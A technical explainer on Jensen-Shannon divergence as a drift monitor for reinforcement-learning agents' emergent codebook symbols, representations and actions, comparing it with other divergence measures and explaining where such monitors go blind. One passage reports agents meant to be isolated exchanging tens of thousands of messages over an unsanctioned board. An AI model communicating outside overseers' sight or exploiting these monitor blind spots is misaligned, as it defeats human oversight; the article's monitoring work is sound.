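# Jensen-Shannon divergence as a drift detector for learned symbols, representations and policies in reinforcement learning

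## What is monitored when learning agents are watched for drift

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no outcome in common. One proposal in reinforcement learning is to use it to detect drift by counting what a learning agent does or emits in two periods, computing the JSD between the two sets of frequencies, and treating a large value as a reason to investigate. How useful that value is depends largely on what is counted and what could have changed the counts.

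### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step it takes an action in its current state, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) writes the environment as a distribution p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the reward accumulated over a whole run.

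A policy is a set of probability distributions over actions, one per state, so the divergence between an old policy and a new one can be computed directly. Data from inside the agent may need to be converted into distributions first. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent that keeps an internal state, updates it after every observation and passes it to the policy. A neural network agent encodes its input as a vector of activations, called its representation, which an overseer can log along with the actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents train together in one environment, an overseer can also log messages if the agents have a channel for sending them.

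### A sender, a receiver and two symbols

The smallest useful example comes from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a version with two states, two messages and two acts. Suppose, for example, that a parcel is in a red box or a blue box, with equal probability. The sender sees where the parcel is and sends symbol A or B. The receiver sees only the symbol and opens one box. Both agents get a reward of 1 if that box contains the parcel and 0 if not.

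A and B have no preset meaning for either agent. Freeborn describes the learning with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one A ball and one B ball. The receiver has one urn for each symbol, and each starts with one red ball and one blue ball. In every round, each agent draws a ball from the relevant urn and acts on it. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn.

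At the start, the sender and receiver succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the parcel is in the red box, the sender happens to emit A and the receiver happens to open red. The sender now emits A for a red-box parcel with probability 2/3, and the receiver opens red on hearing A with probability 2/3. If the next parcel is in the red box, their chance of success is 11/18, or 61%. If it is in the blue box, their chance drops to 5/12, because the sender is still equally likely to emit either symbol and the receiver is now more likely to open the wrong box on hearing A. Averaged over both boxes, the chance is 51.4%. The gain is tiny, but each further success adds more balls, and the early luck can become a convention.

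There are exactly two perfect conventions. Either A goes with red and B with blue, or the other way round. Both earn the full reward and carry one bit per symbol, so the reward gives no reason to prefer one.

Researchers have had neural networks play much the same game since about 2016, in a field called emergent communication. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes the common variant, in which a sender network observes an object and emits a sequence of discrete tokens, and a receiver network has to pick that object out from a set of distractors. Training then adjusts both networks based on the reward. The tokens mean nothing at first and acquire a use only through repeated trials.

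In the parcel game, the two agents can succeed perfectly only if they agree about the symbols, but this is not true in every setting. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) puts the sender and the receiver in separate environments, hides the receiver's action from the sender, and measures whether the agents interpret the signals alike separately from whether they succeed. High reward is therefore poor evidence of what the symbols mean to each agent.

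### From vectors to countable symbols

The parcel game has two symbols because its designer specified them. A neural network without predefined symbols uses vectors of real numbers, and two such vectors almost never match exactly, so a tally would count nearly every vector only once.

A codebook gets round this. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that squeezes its input through a list of K learned vectors and then tries to rebuild the input from what is left. An encoder turns the input x into a vector z(x). The model measures the distance from z(x) to each of the codebook vectors e₁ to e_K and keeps the nearest:

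k = argmin over j of ‖z(x) − e_j‖

The index k is the symbol. A decoder receives the codebook vector e_k in place of z(x) and reconstructs the input from it. Training simultaneously pushes the reconstruction to resemble the input, the codebook vectors to move towards the encoder outputs assigned to them, and those outputs to stay close to their codebook vectors. The nearest-vector step has no usable gradient, so van den Oord and colleagues copy the gradient from the decoder's input back to the encoder's output.

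A codebook might have four vectors in the plane, numbered 1 to 4, at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Encoder outputs of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) are both nearest to (1, 0), so both give symbol 3. If the output then moves slightly further, to (0.45, 0.4), the nearest vector is (0, 0) and the symbol changes to 1.

This makes messages countable. A window of ten thousand messages reduces to K counts, and dividing each count by ten thousand gives an estimated probability distribution, to which any measure of distance between distributions applies. The method also works on an agent that sends no messages. *Harnessing Discrete Representations For Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a VQ-VAE to turn an agent's own encoding of its input into discrete codes, which one could also count.

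Each codebook vector stands for a cluster of encoder outputs (*Generative Models*, 2026), so two inputs with the same index can no longer be told apart. The amount of detail lost depends on the size of the codebook and the number of indices used per input. Van den Oord and colleagues reduced colour images of 128 by 128 pixels to a 32 by 32 grid of indices from a codebook of 512, which takes about 42.6 times fewer bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. When they reduced video-game frames to three indices (27 bits per frame), the layout of the room mostly survived, but the decoder had to make up the textures. Speech reconstructions kept the words but changed the prosody.

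Because of this loss, a representation can drift a fair distance inside its cluster without changing the symbol counts a monitor tracks, while a slight shift near a boundary can change many symbols at once. In the four-vector example, the encoder output first moved by 0.36 and the symbol stayed the same, then moved by 0.15 and the symbol changed. The codebook vectors also move during training, so index 3 in one month may not cover the same inputs as index 3 in the next.

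Discrete messages can also reduce performance. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared them with continuous messages in three cooperative games in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. In Multi-Walker, where simulated two-legged robots carry a package together, messages of one symbol from a short list did about as well as continuous vectors. In a predator-prey game, bit-string messages matched continuous ones only once there were 2³² (about four billion) possible strings. With that many possibilities, a monitor would rarely see the same message twice, so it could not usefully estimate how often each one occurs. The proposal depends on counting messages, so it needs a small codebook and a task that agents can still perform well with one.

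### What counts as drift

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines drift as a change in the distribution that generates the data. An equivalent definition, which is easier to work with, is that drift occurs exactly when data and time are statistically dependent, so that a sample's arrival time gives some information about its likely value. The change may be abrupt or smooth, and it may include a period in which the old and new distributions alternate. Old distributions may also return.

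In practice, a monitor collects samples over a window, and these follow the average distribution over that window rather than the distribution at any instant. A sender that emits only A in the first half of every window and only B in the second half is constantly drifting under this definition, yet each window shows an even split of A and B.

The definition does not specify the cause of drift, which is mainly what an overseer of a learning agent wants to know. The environment may change, so that the same action in the same state leads to different outcomes or rewards. The agent may change, so that its policy assigns different probabilities to actions in the same state. Or both may stay the same while the agent happens to encounter a different mix of states.

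Symbol counts can shift because the mix of inputs changed or because the agent changed. If the sender emits A for 90% of red-box parcels and 10% of blue-box parcels, and parcels are split evenly between the boxes, A makes up half of all symbols. If 80% of the parcels in some window are in the red box, A rises to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), even though the sender has not changed. A also rises to 74% if the parcels stay evenly split but the sender is retrained to emit A for 98% of red-box parcels and half of blue-box parcels. The retrained sender is much less informative, but no statistic of the symbol frequencies alone can distinguish the two cases.

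A change in the environment can be even harder to spot from the symbols at first. If someone swaps the labels on the boxes so that "open red" opens the blue one, rewards collapse immediately, but the agents' use of symbols stays exactly the same unless they start to relearn.

With several learners, the line between agent and environment also depends on the observer. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes the moving-target problem, in which all agents adapt at the same time, so each one perceives a non-stationary environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that this can occur even when the environment itself is stationary, and that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies. In the parcel game, the receiver can't distinguish a sender that has switched conventions from a change in the rules of the world,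 but an overseer who logs the states, symbols and actions can.

The symbols themselves can drift in two ways. *Frequency drift* is a change in how often each symbol or action occurs. *Mapping drift* is a change in which state prompts a symbol or which action follows it, regardless of how often the symbol occurs. Hinder and colleagues make a closely related distinction for labelled data between "virtual" drift, a change in how the inputs are distributed, and "real" drift, a change in which label goes with a given input. A jump from one perfect convention in the parcel game to the other is pure mapping drift.

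### The proposal, and the channel built for it

To monitor agents for drift, an overseer picks a reference window, which may stay fixed or move along behind the present, and a current window. The overseer estimates the distribution of symbols or actions in each, computes the JSD between them, and investigates if the result passes a threshold. Many drift detectors work this way, comparing some measure of change with an alarm level. The scheme's main attraction, where agents have made up their own symbols, is that no one has to work out what the symbols mean. Monitoring communication between agents is a practical concern, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned board, though in more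 or less readable words rather than codebook indices.

In *AI Mother Tongue*, Liu (2025) connected two reinforcement learners through a codebook channel. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Liu (2026) added JSD monitoring of the symbols sent through such a channel.

In the 2025 preprint, Liu first trains a VQ-VAE on reconstruction, and the two agents then share it and its codebook. Agent A receives the encoding of a handwritten digit and sends a short sequence of codebook indices, and Agent B replies with its own sequence. The policy networks choose which indices to send, so the symbol frequencies are also action frequencies. A fixed rule converts each sequence into a move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent cooperates if the first index is below K/2 and defects otherwise. Both agents train on their joint reward. Liu reports that over 10,000 rounds the agents tried various sequences, reached a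 stable reward after about 200 rounds, and then mostly repeated one "cooperate" sequence.

The set-up gives reasons to doubt Liu's interpretation of this as the spontaneous emergence of an efficient language. The K/2 rule fixes half of every symbol's meaning in advance. In Liu's equations, Agent B receives the image encoding directly, so it can learn about the digit without Agent A. The agents also have little to communicate, because mutual cooperation earns the pair 8 or 10 points and any other combination earns at most 4, whatever the digit is. (In the text, the payoffs depend on whether the digit is even or odd, but the reward formula uses the number of the round.) Two agents that ignored each other and always sent the same cooperative sequence would earn the maximum. Li and colleagues use the term positive signalling for messages that relate to what the sender observes or does, and a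 sender that repeats one sequence regardless of the image does not meet that definition with respect to the image.

The channel can still be monitored, because its symbols are integers from a known, finite list and can be counted. But a large drift in those counts may reflect ordinary learning, which is how Liu explains the first 200 rounds. Over those rounds the pair went from scattered symbols to a single favourite, which is about as large a frequency drift as a codebook allows.

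## Jensen-Shannon divergence and how it differs from other measures

Suppose a monitor logs the symbols an agent emits from a codebook of four. Their frequencies are p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) in the reference window and q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) in the current window, so a tenth of all emissions has shifted from symbol 1 to symbol 4. If these frequencies are the true probabilities and not estimates with sampling error, the JSD between the two windows is 0.0174 bits. That looks tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, but its meaning isn't obvious from the number alone.

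### From entropy to JSD

An outcome with probability p_i carries log₂(1/p_i) bits of surprise. That is 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads and 3.32 bits for symbol 4 in the reference window. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprise:

H(p) = Σ p_i log₂(1/p_i)

An agent that always emits the same symbol has an entropy of 0, and an even spread over four symbols has the maximum, 2 bits. In the example, H(p) is 1.846 bits and H(q) is higher, at 1.971 bits, because the current window is closer to an even spread. Comparing entropies is not enough to detect drift, since swapping the frequencies of symbols 1 and 4 would leave the entropy unchanged.

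Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions symbol by symbol:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log₂(p_i/q_i)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to encode symbols from p with a code designed for q. In the example, KL(p‖q) is 0.066 bits and KL(q‖p) is 0.075 bits, so the value depends on which window comes first. If a symbol has positive probability under p but zero probability under q, KL(p‖q) is infinite.

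JSD avoids both problems by comparing each window with their equal mixture, m = (p + q)/2, which here is (0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15):

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The two KL terms are 0.0186 and 0.0163 bits, and their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.0174 bits. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, it is 0.0121 nats. Symbols 2 and 3 contribute nothing. The probabilities of symbols 1 and 4 both changed by 0.1, but symbol 4 contributes 0.0123 bits and symbol 1 only 0.0052, because the same change is relatively larger for the rarer symbol.

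A second form follows from splitting the logarithms. KL(p‖m) equals Σ p_i log₂(1/m_i) − H(p), and KL(q‖m) splits the same way. When the two are averaged, the terms in log₂(1/m_i) combine into the entropy of the mixture:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

JSD is the entropy of the mixed windows minus the average entropy of the individual windows. In the example, this is again 1.9261 − 1.9087 = 0.0174 bits.

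Sibson introduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence in 1969 as the "information radius", according to *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021). Jianhua Lin gave it its present name in 1991. In *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002) used it to cut sequences of symbols into segments, which is close to what a drift monitor does.

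### What one symbol reveals about its window

The entropy form leads to a third reading of JSD, as the mutual information between a symbol and the window it came from. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose a window, Z, and then draw one symbol, X, from it. Without knowing Z, X follows the mixture m, so its entropy is H(m). Once Z is known, the remaining entropy is H(p) or H(q), which averages ½ H(p) + ½ H(q). Subtracting this average from H(m) gives the mutual information between X and Z, which equals the JSD. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) uses this identity to show that JSD lies between 0 and 1 bit.

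Mutual information is symmetric, so JSD is also the average information that one symbol provides about which window it came from. Before the symbol is seen, the two windows are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Symbol 1 raises the probability of the reference window to 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and symbol 4 lowers it to 33%. Symbols 2 and 3, which make up half of all draws, leave it at 50%. On average, seeing one symbol reduces the uncertainty by 0.0174 bits, to 0.9826. The total information from independent symbols is at most the sum of what each provides alone, so it would take at least 58 symbols to provide the full bit needed to identify the window, and in practice many more.

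This is also a statement about classifiers. Imagine a program that sees one sample and outputs the probability that it came from the reference window. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of log₂(1/r), where r is the probability it gave to the correct window. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025), in *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, give a new derivation of a known bound, which in bits is:

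1 − cross-entropy ≤ JSD

The two sides are equal for the ideal classifier, which outputs the 57%, 50% and 33% worked out above. A worse classifier lowers the bound. One that outputs 80% for symbol 1, 20% for symbol 4 and 50% for the rest leans the right way on both symbols, but it is so overconfident that its cross-entropy is 1.061 bits. The bound is then −0.061, which is useless because the divergence is never negative.

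The bound is mostly useful when an overseer can't estimate JSD by counting symbols. The overseer could instead train a classifier to distinguish raw representation vectors from the two windows, which gives a lower bound on their JSD without a codebook. A high bound on held-out samples is evidence of change, but a bound near zero may only mean that the classifier is poor.

Two windows can have a low JSD and still be told apart better than by chance. The best way to guess which window a symbol came from is to pick the one where that symbol is more likely. Corander and colleagues give the error rate of this method as Σ min(½p_i, ½q_i), which is 45% here. The method is therefore right 55% of the time from one symbol, against 50% for a coin flip, although the JSD is under 0.02 bits.

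### Symmetry, the ceiling and new symbols

JSD is symmetric because swapping p and q leaves the mixture unchanged. The overseer therefore does not have to choose one window as the reference, but the score also does not show the direction of the change. An agent that shifts from using varied symbols to favouring one gets the same score as an agent that makes the opposite shift.

JSD is at most 1 bit because Z is a coin flip, so a symbol can carry no more than one bit of information about it. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that JSD equals 1 bit exactly when the distributions do not overlap. A collapse onto one symbol, like the one Liu reports, therefore scores below 1 bit if that symbol was already in use. Going from an even spread over four symbols to just one of them scores 0.549 bits, and starting from 32 symbols scores 0.899 bits.

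The 1-bit maximum also assumes equal weights. Corander and colleagues treat a more general version in which the mixture takes a share π from one distribution and 1 − π from the other, and the maximum is the entropy of that split. Scores from two monitors that weight their windows differently are therefore not on the same scale. For example, if an overseer pools a reference window with a current window one-ninth as long, the split is 90 to 10 and the score cannot exceed 0.469 bits.

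JSD also stays finite when a new symbol appears. Suppose symbol 1 again falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but the lost 0.1 goes to a fifth symbol that never occurred before. KL(q‖p) is now infinite, because it divides by the new symbol's old probability of zero. JSD divides by the mixture probability instead, which is 0.05, and comes to 0.055 bits. A symbol that occurs in only one window, with frequency f, always contributes f/2 bits, so the new symbol accounts for 0.05 of the total. A new symbol that makes up only 1% of emissions therefore adds just 0.005 bits, even if its appearance is cause for alarm.

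The best guesser's accuracy gives another upper limit on JSD. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes, ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|, which is 0.1 in the original example. (Some authors, Corander and colleagues among them, leave out the half.) It equals 1 − 2e, where e is the best guesser's error rate. The uncertainty that remains about the window after one symbol is at least 2e bits, so:

JSD (in bits) ≤ total variation

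*The Differential Entropy of Mixtures* (2018) credits this bound to Lin. The two measures are equal only when each symbol is either equally common in both windows or absent from one. The lectures say that they are equal only when the distributions are identical or do not overlap, which is too strict. For example, the distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) overlap on the first symbol, and both measures are 0.5.

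JSD in nats is also at least half the square of total variation. Given both the upper and lower limits, a single JSD value only loosely determines how much probability has moved. For example, a JSD of 0.0174 bits is compatible with anything from 1.7% to about 15.5% of the probability having moved.

Merging symbols can hide drift but cannot create it. JSD is an f-divergence, meaning that it averages a convex function of the ratio between two distributions. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that no f-divergence can rise when outcomes are merged. If the monitor counts symbols 1 and 4 as one, both windows become (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the JSD drops from 0.0174 bits to 0. Merging symbols 2 and 3 leaves the JSD unchanged because neither symbol's frequency changed between windows. A codebook merges all the vectors in a cluster into one symbol, so if both windows use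 the same codebook, the JSD between symbol counts is at most the JSD between the underlying vectors.

### Distance, small steps and units

JSD is not a distance in the strict sense because it violates the triangle inequality: the JSD between two distributions can exceed the sum of their JSDs to a third. With two symbols, for example, the JSD between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.311 bits, as is the JSD between (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). These sum to about 0.62 bits, but the JSD between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1 bit.

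Taking the square root fixes this. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced a bounded metric closely related to JSD, and later authors call the square root of JSD the Jensen-Shannon distance. The two legs are now 0.558 each, and their sum of 1.116 is more than the direct distance of 1. The original four-symbol change has a distance of 0.132.

The difference matters for slow drift, because JSD grows roughly with the square of a small change. To see why, write p_i as m_i + d_i and q_i as m_i − d_i, so that d_i is half the difference between them. Each symbol contributes, in nats:

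½ [(m_i + d_i) ln(1 + d_i/m_i) + (m_i − d_i) ln(1 − d_i/m_i)]

For small x, ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. Substituting this and dropping higher powers leaves d_i²/(2m_i), and since d_i is half of p_i − q_i:

JSD (in nats) ≈ ⅛ Σ (p_i − q_i)²/m_i

For the running example, this approximation gives ⅛ × (0.01/0.35 + 0.01/0.15) = 0.0119 nats, and the exact value is 0.0121 nats. It is less accurate when the new fifth symbol is added, giving 0.041 bits instead of 0.055, because it assumes small relative changes and a jump from zero is not small in that sense.

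If the agent makes the original change in ten equal steps and the monitor compares each step with the one before, each comparison gives a JSD of only about 0.00018 bits. The ten values add up to 0.0018 bits, a tenth of the JSD for the whole change, so adding up successive JSD values badly understates a gradual change. By the triangle inequality, the Jensen-Shannon distances of the ten steps add up to at least 0.132, the distance for the whole change. Their sum is therefore an upper limit on how far the agent has moved.

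Units are easy to get wrong. The function in the Python library SciPy returns the distance rather than the divergence, and it uses natural logarithms by default. On the example it returns 0.110, whereas the divergence is 0.0174 in bits or 0.0121 in nats, and the distance in bits is 0.132. With the same data, a threshold of 0.1 would therefore trigger an alarm on SciPy's default output but not on JSD in bits.

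### What other measures register

The alternatives differ mainly in how they treat rare symbols and whether they take account of how similar two symbols are.

KL divergence from the reference reflects how rare a symbol used to be. Suppose a symbol rises to 1% of emissions in a two-symbol system. KL(q‖p) is 0.052 bits if the symbol's earlier frequency was one in ten thousand, and 0.119 bits if it was one in a million. JSD barely changes, from 0.0047 to 0.0050 bits, because the mixture puts the symbol at about half a percent in both cases. KL is therefore the more sensitive measure for an overseer who cares about signals that were almost unheard of, but it is infinite if the symbol was truly absent.

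Dorent and colleagues derive the tightest possible lower bound on KL for any given JSD. The distributions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) lie exactly on this bound, with a JSD of 0.311 bits and a KL of 1 bit in one direction. Any two windows with that JSD therefore have a KL of at least 1 bit in both directions. However, a large KL does not guarantee a large JSD, because a tiny probability of a new symbol makes KL infinite while JSD stays close to 0.

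The Pearson chi-square divergence, Σ (q_i − p_i)²/p_i, is even more sensitive to rare symbols. It is about 1 when the symbol rises from one in ten thousand to 1%, and about 100 when it rises from one in a million. Dividing by the mixture instead of the reference gives the sum in the approximation above, which for small changes is about eight times JSD in nats. Endres and Schindelin likewise describe the square root of the chi-square distance as an asymptotic approximation to their metric. The choice between JSD and this symmetric chi-square therefore matters little unless the changes are large.

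Banks use the population stability index to check whether the inputs to a model have shifted. It is Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i/q_i), the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, in nats. It can grow without limit as relative changes become more extreme in either direction, including when a symbol almost disappears. In the running example it is 0.098, again about eight times the JSD in nats. With the new fifth symbol it is infinite, so people usually replace the zero with a small number. Using 0.0001 gives 0.72 and using 0.000001 gives 1.18, so the score depends heavily on a choice that has nothing to do with the agent.

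Total variation measures how much probability has moved and treats all symbols alike. It is 0.1 whether the 0.1 probability lost by symbol 1 goes to symbol 4 or to a new symbol, while JSD is about three times as high when it goes to a new symbol. Total variation is the better measure for an overseer who wants to know what share of emissions changed. JSD is better for giving extra weight to new and rare symbols without letting them dominate the result completely.

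Unlike these measures, Wasserstein distance uses the positions of the codebook vectors. It multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance it travels, and is the smallest possible total of these products when turning one distribution into the other. If symbols 1 to 4 stand for the vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the example moves 0.1 of the probability between the first and fourth vectors, a distance of 1.41, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.14. If the fourth vector were at (10, 10) instead, the Wasserstein distance would be 1.41, while JSD would still be 0.0174 bits.

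Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also accounts for how similar vectors are, using a function called a kernel to score each pair. Squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs within the reference window, plus the average within the current window, minus twice the average between vectors from different windows. Like Wasserstein distance, MMD works on raw vectors without a codebook. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, over a distance scale that the user has to choose.

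### Two distributions that do not overlap

JSD works worst when the two windows share no values, because it doesn't measure how far apart the values are. Suppose every sample in the reference window is 0. JSD is 1 bit whether the samples in the current window are all 0.1 or all 10. The table compares this case with the two changes to the four-symbol example. For these calculations, the new fifth symbol is at (2, 0) and MMD uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

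| Measure | 0.1 moves to symbol 4 | 0.1 moves to a new symbol | No overlap, 0.1 apart | No overlap, 10 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD (bits) | 0.017 | 0.055 | 1 | 1 |
| KL(q‖p) (bits) | 0.075 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson chi-square | 0.125 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Population stability index | 0.098 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
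| Wasserstein distance | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10 |
| MMD | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.41 |

Only Wasserstein distance keeps growing in proportion to the gap. MMD separates the near case from the far one, but it also levels off. With this kernel, it is 1.41 for a gap of 10 and for a gap of 100.

JSD does register movement while some overlap remains. If samples are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 and the interval shifts by a distance s, the JSD between the original and shifted distributions is s bits until s reaches 1. Beyond that, the intervals no longer overlap, and the JSD stays at 1 bit however far apart they are. The monitor still shows that the windows differ completely, but it cannot show whether the agent is moving further away or coming back.

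How much this matters depends on what the symbols are. If A and B are arbitrary labels with no notion of closeness between them, there is no distance for JSD to miss. With codebook indices, JSD can overstate a small change. If every encoder output moves across a cluster boundary, from (0.51, 0) to (0.49, 0) with the four vectors above, the JSD rises from 0 to 1 bit. Wasserstein distance between the codebook vectors also overstates the change, because it treats the switch of symbol as a movement of 1. To measure how small the change was, the overseer has to apply Wasserstein distance or MMD to the encoder outputs themselves.

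## Which distributions to compare

JSD can compare any two distributions over the same outcomes, so an overseer could apply it to almost anything an agent emits, computes or does. The choice of distributions greatly affects the score. An unchanged agent can score 0 on one set of distributions and 0.073 bits on another, while an agent that has completely reversed its behaviour can score 1 bit on one and 0 on the other.

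### Symbols and their order

The simplest choice is to compare how often each symbol occurs, as in the four-symbol example. The JSD between these frequencies can rise because of retraining, a new mix of inputs, or both.

Symbol frequencies don't capture order. Suppose a sender strictly alternates between A and B in the reference window, then picks each symbol by a fair coin flip in the current one. A makes up half the symbols in both windows, so the JSD between the symbol frequencies is 0. The frequencies of neighbouring pairs do change. The reference window contains only the pairs AB and BA, at 50% each, while AA, AB, BA and BB each make up 25% of the pairs in the current window. The JSD between the pair frequencies is 0.311 bits.

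For longer sequences, the overseer counts every string of n consecutive symbols in the log, including overlapping ones, and compares the frequencies of the strings. The score for pairs is never lower than the score for single symbols (apart from small effects at the ends of a window), because ignoring the second symbol of each pair merges outcomes. If the pair score rises and the single-symbol score doesn't, the agent has changed how it combines its symbols. The drawback is that a codebook of 32 symbols has 1,024 possible pairs and 32,768 possible triples, so most triples would rarely or never occur in a window of ten thousand symbols.

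When messages have a fixed length, an option that takes less computation is to calculate a separate JSD for each position. If an agent switches from always sending AB to always sending BA, A and B each still make up half of the symbols overall, but the JSD at the first position is 1 bit. This would suit the channel in Liu's 2025 preprint, where only the first index of a message determines the move.

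### Continuous representations

To count representations, the overseer first has to group similar vectors. The most direct method is binning, which divides each dimension into intervals and counts the vectors in each cell of the grid. With ten intervals per dimension, the grid has 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

Binning each dimension separately avoids this growth in the number of bins but loses the relations between dimensions. Suppose two activations are always equal in the reference window, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and always opposite in the current window. Each activation is still 0 half the time, so the JSD for each is 0 bits, but the JSD between the joint distributions is 1 bit.

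Clustering works better with many dimensions. An algorithm such as k-means finds K centres among the reference vectors, and the overseer assigns every vector from both windows to its nearest centre and compares the counts. A codebook works the same way, except that the network learns the centres during training. With any of these methods, a rise in the divergence means that the vectors now fall in different regions because the inputs or the encoder changed.

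Both windows must use the same cells. If the overseer clusters each window separately, the algorithm numbers the clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 7 in one window need not correspond to cluster 7 in the other.

### Why symbol 7 may not stay symbol 7

Retraining the encoder can cause the same problem even if the overseer keeps the cells fixed, because training can change the representation's coordinates without changing the network's output. Suppose the encoder outputs a vector z and the next layer computes the product w · z. If training rotates z and w in the same way, the product and the agent's behavior stay the same. But the vectors have moved, so a fixed codebook may give them different indices.

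Suppose the codebook has vectors 1 to 4 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and all encoder outputs rotate a quarter turn anticlockwise around the centre of the square. The next layer can undo this rotation, though it also has to adjust a constant term because the rotation is not around the origin. Outputs at (0, 0) move to (1, 0), so symbol 1 becomes symbol 3. Similarly, 3 becomes 4, 4 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 1. If the old frequencies were (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the new ones are (0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2), and the JSD is 0.080 bits. This is more than four times the 0.0174 bits for moving a tenth of all emissions from symbol 1 to symbol 4, even though the agent behaves exactly as it did before the rotation.

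The JSD can also fail to detect a change. If all four symbols were equally common, the rotation would leave the JSD at 0, even though every symbol would then stand for different inputs.

Burgos and Polani (2015) encountered a version of this labelling problem in *An informational study of the evolution of codes and of emerging concepts*, where they simulated populations of agents that evolve a shared code. They defined a code as the probability of each output given each sensor state, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between two agents' codes. They point out that this distance is meaningful only if each sensor state's label refers to the same condition for both agents. With four sensor states and four outputs, there are 24 one-to-one codes, which are all equally informative, but the distance between two of them can be large.

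Whether relabelling is harmless depends on what receives the symbols. In one of Burgos and Polani's examples, a listener gets 0.919 bits about the environment from its own sensor and also receives messages from two other agents, without knowing which agent sent each message. If the two agents use the same code, the listener's total rises to 0.979 bits. If they use opposite codes, the messages add nothing. In the rotation example, nothing was lost because the later layers of the network adapted along with the encoder, but a second agent that still used the old convention would misread the messages.

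An overseer who has kept a copy of the old encoder and codebook can check for relabelling by running the same test inputs through the old and new versions and tabulating which new symbols replace each old one. If each old symbol maps to exactly one new symbol, and no two map to the same one, only the names have changed, and the overseer can rename the symbols before computing JSD. If the inputs behind one old symbol are now spread over several new ones, the encoder groups its inputs differently.

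Running the inputs from both windows through the old encoder keeps the labels stable, but the JSD then depends only on the inputs. It is therefore 0 if the agent changes but its inputs don't.

### How far the codebook has moved

If the codebook keeps training, the overseer can also measure how far its vectors have moved. This means saving the K vectors at the time of the reference window and averaging the distance each one has travelled since:

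displacement = (1/K) Σ ‖e_k(now) − e_k(reference)‖

For example, if vector 3 moves from (1, 0) to (1.3, 0.4) and the other three don't move, its displacement is 0.5 and the average is 0.125. Weighting each displacement by how often the symbol occurs keeps rarely used vectors from dominating the average. If symbol 3 makes up 20% of emissions, the weighted average is 0.1.

Displacement complements JSD because it detects shifts in the encoder outputs that the codebook follows during training. Suppose all the encoder outputs gradually shift by (5, 5) and the codebook moves with them. Every input keeps its index, so the JSD between symbol counts is 0, but the displacement is 7.07. If the overseer freezes the codebook, displacement is always 0, and the same shift would change the symbol counts instead.

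Displacement has no upper limit and scales with the activations. If training doubles every activation and the next layer halves its weights to compensate, the vectors move but the agent acts as before. In the rotation example, if the codebook rotated along with the encoder, every vector would move by exactly 1. A large displacement is therefore weak evidence that behaviour has changed, but a better reason to check whether an index still covers the same inputs.

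### Pooled actions

Actions mostly avoid the labelling problem because the environment defines them, so "left" still means left after retraining. The simplest approach is to pool all the actions in a window, whatever state the agent was in, and compare the frequencies.

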